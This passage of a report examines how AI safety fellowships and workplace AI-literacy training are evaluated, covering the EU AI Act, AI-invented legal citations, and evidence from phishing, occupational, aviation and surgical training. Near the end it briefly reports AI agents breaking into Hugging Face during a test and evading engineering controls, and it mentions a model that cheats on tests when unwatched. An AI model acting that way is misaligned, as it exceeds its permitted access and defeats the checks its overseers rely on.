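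That is too few for a reliable answer from one round. Detecting the difference between 70% and 55% would take roughly 160 people in each group, so programmes would have to combine several years' data or pool their results. They would also learn little about the very best applicants from this method. If one exceptional fellow accounts for half of a cohort's value, an estimate based on the people who barely got in could be far too low, or too high if that fellow would have succeeded without the fellowship.

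### The programmes' replies

In the discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the fellowship's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to place only people who would never have got there otherwise. This is a fair answer, particularly for someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. But researchers could also measure speed by comparing how long narrowly admitted and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first safety job.

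Kidd also pointed to stronger claims from alumni. In the same survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though this figure combines two very different answers. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said the organisation would not exist without the programme. He is well placed to judge that, and one such case might justify many ordinary placements.

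According to Kidd, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but has not published the investigations. They may be excellent, but outsiders cannot check or learn from them. Kidd objected to assigning places at random, arguing that time is short and a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting damage. That objection has some merit, but it does not apply to analysing past application scores, which would not change who gets in.

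Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot Impact's AI safety course, was more pessimistic in 2024, writing that because students are already interested, "you'll never know" what they did because of the course. A survey of graduates can't show this, but an oversubscribed course could get close to an answer by randomly assigning some suitable applicants to a later start date and comparing the two groups before the second one begins. The later group would wait a few months rather than be turned away.

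### Careers and safer systems

None of these evaluations measured whether any AI system became safer. MATS counts more than 150 papers by its fellows, with over 7,400 citations. These figures are closer to a measure of safety than a count of jobs is, but a citation doesn't show that a developer used the paper or that it prevented a failure.

As Kidd points out, the gap is understandable because the main benefit should be a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly in the near term. Substitute measures can be misleading. For instance, researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was good for safety overall. It makes chatbots follow instructions better, but it also made them much easier to sell.

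Evaluators could still measure an outcome between whether graduates get jobs and whether they help prevent a catastrophe, such as how well they find and fix faults in AI models. Cowgill and colleagues judged engineers by the errors in their algorithms, and the organisers of a safety course could do much the same. They could give graduates and people on the waiting list the same AI model with several hidden faults, such as a tendency to cheat on tests when nobody seems to be watching. Assessors who didn't know who had taken the course would then count the faults each person found, fixed and introduced.

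## Workplace training: legal duties, coverage and results

AI safety fellowships train people who have already decided to work in the field, but most people who use AI in their jobs depend largely on their employers to learn how it fails. In the European Union, Article 4 of the AI Act requires employers to help them learn this.

### How the European duty changed

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission later proposed to remove this duty and make itself and the member states responsible instead (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Aholainen (2026), in *EU AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament and data protection authorities wanted to keep a direct obligation on organisations, while the Council, which represents national governments, preferred the softer approach.

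The lawmakers compromised in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and replaced Article 4. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

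An inspector visiting the benefits office could have asked under the old wording whether the clerk knew enough to use the summaries safely, but under the new wording can ask only what the office did to help the clerk learn. According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. The preamble also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and penalties, but employers who don't see it as a priority are the ones who most need a legal duty.

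No regulator could enforce the stricter version of the duty while it applied. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, six days after the new wording took effect, and can use them only where governments have set up those authorities. National Law Review reports that the Commission's 2025 guidance left penalties to national law, and that people who suffered harm could already bring private claims. So for the first 18 months, compliance depended on employers' goodwill and their fear of being sued.

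### People who oversee high-risk systems

The Act sets a higher standard for people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use for recruitment or dismissal. Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is much closer to what the clerk needs. An overseer who spots an error but can't overrule the system lacks authority, and one with 80 cases a day and no time to check them arguably lacks support.

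However, the Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement along with most other rules on high-risk systems:

| Duty | What the organisation must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, original wording | Ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy | 2 February 2025 to 26 July 2026 |
| Article 4, amended wording | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since 27 July 2026 |
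| Article 26(2), stand-alone high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(2), high-risk systems built into regulated products | The same | From 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, the Act's main training requirement for someone who oversees a hiring system is therefore the general duty in Article 4, even though the Commission's guidance, as summarised by Data Protection Report (2025), said that literacy mattered more for human overseers than for other staff. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which is a better reason to postpone rules on testing and documentation than to postpone training.

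### National support and public servants

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur lets employers choose the format of their AI training. They do not have to use a standard course, obtain an outside certificate or appoint an AI officer, and supervisory authorities will not routinely check their plans in advance. The agency suggests starting with the basics, then covering the AI systems the organisation uses, and finally training people for their roles. Small and medium-sized firms can get free help from a network of about 100 AI instructors, which weakens the argument that training is too expensive for them.

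Public bodies have the same duty when they use AI. European Digital Innovation Hubs offer digital training to them as well as to smaller companies. In the United States, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented material, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of AI and legal authority. Even with a policy, court staff may still need training to recognise such material.

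A recent English case shows that public servants also need to know when not to use AI. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim personal statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal let the four-year sentence stand but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A clear rule about evidence would have been more useful to the officer than a lesson on hallucinations, because the officer asked for an emotional text and might have been satisfied with one that contained no factual error.

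### Counting trained workers

The European duty doesn't produce a count of trained workers. Employers can choose their own measures, and the Bundesnetzagentur advises them to keep records in case they have to prove compliance. Those records may show who attended and for how long, but they stay with the employer, so a national estimate would have to come from a survey of workers or firms.

Such a survey would need specific questions, because someone could truthfully answer yes to "Have you had AI training?" after either a 20-minute video on writing prompts or a course lasting several days. It should have separate questions on training in productive use and training in risk, because the Boston Consulting Group experiment suggested that learning to prompt may make people less likely to notice mistakes. It should also record when the training took place, since a course from 2023 would not have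 covered AI agents.

Law firms illustrate why AI use is a poor measure of training. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, bar AI for most coursework, so their students may get most of their supervised practice with AI from an employer, if they get any.

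Even a good survey could mislead if it compared trained and untrained staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. In its claims department of 200, 70% check AI output because their manager insists on it. Among the other 800, 30% check. The company trains 150 people from the claims department and 50 from elsewhere, and the course changes nobody's behaviour. The shares who check are then:

Trained: (150 × 0.70 + 50 × 0.30) ÷ 200 = 60%

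Untrained: (50 × 0.70 + 750 × 0.30) ÷ 800 = 32.5%

The company could announce that trained staff are almost twice as likely to check AI output, even though the course had no effect. The bias can also make the course look harmful. If the company first trains the people who use AI most, they will have more opportunities to break its AI policy than colleagues who never use a chatbot.

Comparing people within the same department would remove much of this distortion, but keen employees might still volunteer first. The company could avoid that by training whole departments in random order. It should also check a sample of employees' work, because people who have taken the course know they are expected to say they verify AI output.

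### Warnings to lawyers

Few offices publish their AI mistakes, but judges often describe them in written decisions. In the best-known case, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The blogger Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

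The case was a very clear warning about one specific error, with a named penalty, and it reached people whose profession already required accuracy. Yet by 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had found 2,334 cases worldwide in which someone relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Another 117 had followed by late November.

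Some 1,390 of the 2,334 cases, about 60%, date from 2026, so the problem has grown much larger since 2025. But the number of cases has fallen every quarter within 2026. At the pace of its first eight weeks, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though that figure will probably rise as Charlotin finds more of the recent decisions.

In the summer, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reported 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, and cited a projection of 1,200 to 1,300 by the end of the year. Doubling the first-half count gives only 1,148, so the projection depends on continued growth. It will be too high if US cases have followed the worldwide trend since then.

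*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 incidents by late October. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three in February 2025 and had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. The list includes suspected and disputed incidents, and an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, one was a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented.

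### Who makes the mistake

Training lawyers can't prevent most of these cases, because most of the people responsible are not lawyers. Of the entries in Lee's collection, 64% involve people or companies without a lawyer, including a few lawyers who represented themselves. Another 18% involve lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. If every lawyer checked every citation, the British total would fall by between 18% and 36%. Legal Reader puts the share of US cases involving self-represented people at 60%.

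People who represent themselves in court have no employer to train them and may go to court only once in their lives. They may not learn that chatbots invent cases until a judge finds an invented case in their filing. A notice on the court's filing page or a free citation checker would reach both them and lawyers as they file.

### Rules about checking

American courts and bar associations have responded mostly with rules about filings rather than about the training of the people who write them. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a State Bar of California proposal to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would be vouching that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions another court rule change that requires filers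 to verify their authorities.

These court rules regulate behaviour directly, the third of Kirkpatrick's outcome levels. Lawyers must check their citations, however they learned to do so. By contrast, an employer can comply with Article 4 even if nobody checks anything after the training. The court rules can do without a training requirement partly because anyone with access to the right database can check whether a cited case exists. There is no similar way to check whether a manager was right to reject a job applicant.

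Such rules can hardly explain the decline in 2026. The rules in Texas and those of the California bar were still proposals in October, when cases had already been falling for two quarters. Sanctions had been available for years, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number grew yearly despite predictions that sanctions would deter people. Inconsistent punishment may have weakened the deterrent. Legal Reader reports that similar errors have led to anything from a warning to a suspension.

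Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, although *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, and a tool that searches a legal database may do better than the model alone. If Charlotin is right, redesigned tools led to a decline within a few months, after three years of warnings had failed to do so.

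The decline may also partly reflect a change in the type of error. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now go beyond invented material. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A judge's clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed. A lawyer who has learned to check only that each case exists would miss this second kind of error.

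### Why the count is not enough

Suppose lawyers at a firm use AI to draft 1,000 filings in a year, and 20 of them contain an invented citation. The firm then trains its staff. The next year they draft 3,000 filings with AI, and 30 contain an invented citation. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. Someone who saw only the count would conclude that the training had failed.

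AI use in American courts has grown about as quickly as in this example. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which beSpacific summarises, tested a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, for AI-generated text. According to The Decoder, the detector flagged 1.0% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

We can set this growth against the count of American cases:

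| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases with AI-generated errors, per year | 526 | 1,148 (574 × 2) | 118% |
| Share of complaints flagged as AI text | 10.5% | 18.0% | 71% |

On these figures, cases grew faster than AI use, so the number of cases per AI-written complaint rose by about 27% (2.18 ÷ 1.71 ≈ 1.27). But the shares are consistent with samples of only about 200 complaints a year, with 21 flagged in 2025 and 36 in 2026. With samples that small, the true change in AI use could plausibly be anywhere from almost no growth to nearly tripling, so the error rate may have gone up or down.

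The figures in the table are also not directly comparable. The cases come from state as well as federal courts, and many of the invented citations were probably in later filings rather than in complaints. Better detection or more suspicious judges would raise the count even if lawyers made no more mistakes than before.

Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If 18% began with an AI-written complaint, that would be 54,000. Even if all 1,148 error cases came from those lawsuits, they would make up about 2%. Charlotin likewise says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But the database contains only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about, so the true share could be several times higher.

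To judge whether training works, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings prepared with AI. They would then calculate the share of cited authorities that were invented or misdescribed, including any that judges missed. They could compare this share between lawyers randomly assigned to a course and other lawyers, or between courts with and without a verification rule.

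Software could do some of the checking, but not yet all of it. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its alarms were correct, or about 120 false alarms for every 84 errors found. A newer model would probably do better, but real filings contain a smaller proportion of errors than these excerpts did, which tends to produce more false alarms for each error found.

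### Certificates or competence

The best argument for a legal duty is that it reaches employers who would otherwise do nothing. It also settles who is responsible. If a claimant loses an allowance because nobody told the clerk that the software's summaries could be wrong, the office can't simply blame the clerk or the software company. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. A lawsuit may therefore put more pressure on an employer than an inspection would.

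The duty can also be useful before anyone attends a course. The German agency suggests that an organisation first find out who uses which AI systems, for what purpose and with what risks. A manager who does this might discover that staff use an unapproved chatbot.

The case against the duty is that employers will do whatever is easiest to document. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type of training, its content and length, and who took part, but an attendance list with a course description would supply most of that. The agency also recommends regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives, though the amended Article 4 doesn't require any particular result. IAPP reports that organisations preparing for the stricter Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume this is enough. Organisations that treat Article 26's requirement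 for competent overseers this way are unlikely to take more trouble over Article 4's requirement for "measures".

The objection is persuasive for Article 4 as it now stands, but it applies to how the duty defines compliance. A regulator could ask a benefits office to plant a few known errors among its summaries and report what share its clerks caught and how many correct summaries they rejected. The test would not guarantee any individual's literacy, and an office with good software and experienced staff could pass without buying a course. The test would be excessive for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but much more reasonable for organisations that use high-risk systems. Their regulators have until December 2027 to decide what evidence of competence they will accept.

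## What safety training has achieved in other fields

Almost none of the studies of AI training measured harm, so employers and regulators have little direct evidence of what it prevents. Researchers studying training in older fields have counted clicks on fraudulent emails, injuries at work and deaths after surgery, sometimes across thousands of people.

### Phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one fake email a month. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950, which differed only in the page that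 opened after a click:

| Page after a click | Average failure rate | Median time on page | Lessons completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message (control group) | 13.8% | – | – |
| General tips | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 33% |
| Questions about a sample email | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 16% |
| Tips about the email they had clicked | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24% |
| Questions about the email they had clicked | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 24% |

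The failure rates are simple averages over the trial's ten emails. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its failure rate fall by 29 percentage points, and without a control group it might attribute the drop to the training.

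Most people closed the page within seconds, so the lessons had little chance to work. Employees also saw a lesson only after clicking, so the averages for the trained groups include many people who had never seen one. Yet 56% of all employees clicked at least once during the eight months, so avoiding one email did not guarantee avoiding the next.

Making everyone finish a course may not solve the problem. The hospital system also required annual security training, and employees who had completed it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gains on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only a month. The experiments on AI lessons tested people at most two days after the lesson.

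The most hopeful result is that people who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who had opened one but not finished it. People who finished a static page had no such advantage, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught something. But people had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson and only click a button to finish a static page, so those who finished the interactive lessons may simply have been more conscientious.

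An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training employees after they clicked a phishing link did not make them more resistant and may have made them more susceptible. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues, trained employees did no better than those who had only received an email warning of consequences for future failures, so the benefit may have come more from the reminder than from the training content.

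A small reduction in clicks may also prevent very few break-ins, because an attacker may need only one victim. If 100 people each have a 1.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 84%. Reducing each person's chance by a tenth lowers this only to about 80%. By contrast, every wrong summary the benefits clerk catches can protect a claimant, whatever the other clerks do.

Other measures helped more than training in Lain and colleagues' experiment. Warnings on suspicious emails worked well, and employees who reported such emails helped the company detect new attacks quickly. Ho and colleagues suggest spending money on technical protection instead, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website.

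### Accidents at work

Training has changed behaviour much more in workplaces with physical hazards. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2011), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, found 22 randomised trials and based their conclusions on the better ones:

| Outcome | Adequate studies | Median effect | Strength of evidence that training works |
|---|---|---|---|
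| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | Insufficient (too few studies) |
| Attitudes | 1 | 0.84 | Insufficient (too few studies) |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 | Strong |
| Injuries, illnesses and symptoms | 5 | −0.04 | Insufficient (small, inconsistent effects) |

Each effect is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation. If behaviour scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.09 means the average trained worker behaves more safely than about 86% of untrained workers.

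That figure depends heavily on one Swedish study of office workers, who reported their own behaviour. The study supplied six of the 13 behaviour effects, and without it the median falls to 0.33. Robson and colleagues still reached a verdict of "strong" when they counted each study only once.

In these trials, training improved behaviour but did not measurably improve health, perhaps partly because most of the trials were poorly suited to detecting a fall in injuries. Many measured neck and back pain, often after six months or less, and most of the courses were a single session. The results are therefore consistent with a modest health benefit, but they give employers no reason to expect a large one.

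Reviews that include weaker studies are more favourable. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 35 studies of safety education that counted injuries, and 17 found a significant reduction. Most of the successful programmes combined education with other measures or went beyond lectures. But 14 of the studies had no comparison group, and only four of the eight randomised trials found a significant reduction.

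Researchers disagree about whether engaging methods work better. Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, combined 95 studies and found that active practice was associated with greater knowledge and fewer accidents than lectures or videos. In a later analysis of 113 studies, Burke (2011) found that practice had a considerable advantage only where the hazard was severe, such as fire or toxic chemicals. The proposed explanation is that practising for a frightening event makes people realise what could happen to them, and this dread motivates them to learn. If so, hands-on training would help an officer who checks missile warnings more than it would help someone who uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

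Burke's analyses mostly compared one study's lectures with another study's practical exercises, so differences between the workers or hazards could explain the result. Robson and colleagues looked for trials that compared the two directly and found only four good enough to use. Across three of them, the median difference in behaviour was a negligible 0.06, but two of those three used single sessions of less than an hour. The fourth compared an information sheet with seven sessions over three years for German nursing students. It measured skin disease instead of behaviour and found a much larger effect (0.60). Whether practical exercises work better than lectures remains unsettled, both for workplace safety and for lessons about AI.

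### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists rank protective measures in what they call the hierarchy of controls. The usual version has five levels, from most to least reliable:

| Level | At a workshop saw | In the clerk's office |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Buy the wood ready cut | Do without AI summaries |
| Substitution | Use a less dangerous cutting tool | Use software that only highlights passages in the letter |
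| Engineering controls | Fit a guard over the blade | Block a decision if the dates in the letter and summary differ |
| Administrative controls, including training | Teach safe cutting | Teach clerks to check, and give them time |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear goggles | No close equivalent |

The reasoning is that the lower levels depend on people doing the right thing every time. Suppose a worker's hand passes near an unguarded blade 200 times a day, or 50,000 times in a working year of 250 days. A worker who is careful 99.99% of the time would still lapse five times a year. A fixed guard also protects workers who are tired, new or in a hurry.

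The evidence broadly supports this ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 programmes and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches. These controls worked best when workplaces did not have to decide whether to use them. Training was less effective, particularly when it aimed to reduce injuries in general rather than address a specific hazard. This is a reason to teach clerks about wrong dates and missing conditions in summaries rather than about AI risk in general.

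Despite the ranking, Dyreborg and colleagues say training plays an essential role, though it is "not effective in the absence of other efforts". Workers still have to learn how to fit the guard and when to report that it is broken. The review also lists training among the measures for which evidence is limited, and only about a third of the studies it covered were of high quality. The ranking is mainly an argument against employers using a course as a substitute for a safer tool, a danger that critics of AI literacy also raise.

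### Flight crews and surgical teams

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but investigators concluded that they had not made their concern clear to the captain. Airlines responded to this and similar accidents with crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite warnings and junior crew to give them clearly. They also used checklists and simulators, and crews could report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA.

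Flying has become much safer since then, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the training. Crashes were too rare for a convincing comparison, and aircraft and warning systems improved over the same period. Robert Helmreich, who led the development of the training, used questionnaires about attitudes to safety as an indirect measure of its effect.

Deaths after surgery are common enough for researchers to measure whether training reduces them. Neily, Mills and colleagues studied 182,409 operations at 108 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*. After two months of preparation, each trained hospital closed its operating rooms for a day to train surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks and to use checklists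 to guide briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. The briefings then became compulsory, and coaches held follow-up calls with each hospital for a year.

Annual deaths fell by 18% at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at the 34 that had not yet had the training. After adjustment for patients' risk, deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 at the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 at the others. If the programme caused the whole difference between these two declines, it prevented about two deaths per 1,000 operations, which is a very large benefit for a day of training and a year of coaching.

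The trained hospitals may have improved more partly because they started with more deaths, since an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. When Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was still about 50% greater at the trained ones. Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme. However, when each hospital joined depended on its schedule and readiness, and those ready first may have been more likely to improve anyway.

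A randomised trial did not confirm the benefit. *Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training* (2016) covered 31 hospitals that had already introduced checklists, and assigned some of them to receive aviation-based team training. The review *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* reports that deaths fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The estimated effect was 0.81 (1 means no effect), with a plausible range of 0.38 to 1.72. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit as large as the one in the veterans' hospitals.

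Other studies suggest that training needs supporting procedures. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a small American study in which 23.6% of patients treated before the training had complications, compared with 15.9% after team training alone and 8.2% when the trained team also used a checklist. But the checklist group had only 73 patients, about six of whom had complications, and checklist use was not randomized. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that checklists did not consistently improve outcomes.

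The benefits can also fade. In one programme covered by *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months but had risen to 1.5% a year later. In emergency care, *Translating training to medical practice in trauma care, a literature review* cites an analysis of nine studies of trauma team training that found no reduction in deaths.

The veterans' hospitals are the strongest case for safety training, but they introduced much more than a course. Management made briefings compulsory, junior staff could question surgeons, and coaches followed up by phone for a year. A benefits office that wanted to copy them would start each day with a short discussion of the previous day's AI errors and let any clerk stop using the tool when something looked wrong.

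### How far AI resembles these fields

Surgical teams can learn quickly from a briefing because a missing implant turns up before the operation starts. The clerk gets feedback that quickly only if the office plants known errors among the summaries. Phishing tests already work this way, and they show that feedback does not help if people ignore it. The clerk might respond better, because judging claims is the clerk's job, while most hospital employees see email security as a distraction from theirs.

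Blades and human anatomy change little from year to year, so a safe way of working can stay safe for decades. AI systems change within months, and their errors change too. Lawyers' filings, for example, began to contain misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. Phishing is a closer comparison because attackers also keep changing their methods. Lessons about a particular model's mistakes will therefore need frequent updating, but habits such as checking the original document or raising doubts should stay useful for longer.

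A factory owner can usually fit a guard to a machine, but the benefits office cannot retrain the model that writes its summaries. It can still choose which tasks to give the model, what the screen shows and how many claims a clerk must decide in a day. The developer controls the rest, so the people who take the courses cannot carry out many of the most effective measures themselves. Regulation can help with this. Dyreborg and colleagues found that safety laws and enforcement had relatively modest effects, but that these could add up because they reach so many workers.

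Engineering controls may also be less dependable for capable AI agents than for machines such as saws, because agents can look for ways around them. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. The people who build controls for such agents therefore also need training in how agents get past them, and someone has to keep testing the controls.

The comparison is weakest for catastrophic risk. Airlines could learn from the Portland crash because the rest of the industry survived it, and the veterans' hospitals had enough deaths to measure whether a programme was working. Nobody could learn from human extinction, and a lasting loss of control might leave no chance to correct the mistake. AI companies can still learn from near misses, and they could share them through confidential reporting, as aviation does. The value of those reports would depend on how closely the near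 misses resembled the catastrophe. Engineers could also report and study an agent's escape from a test only if they detected it.
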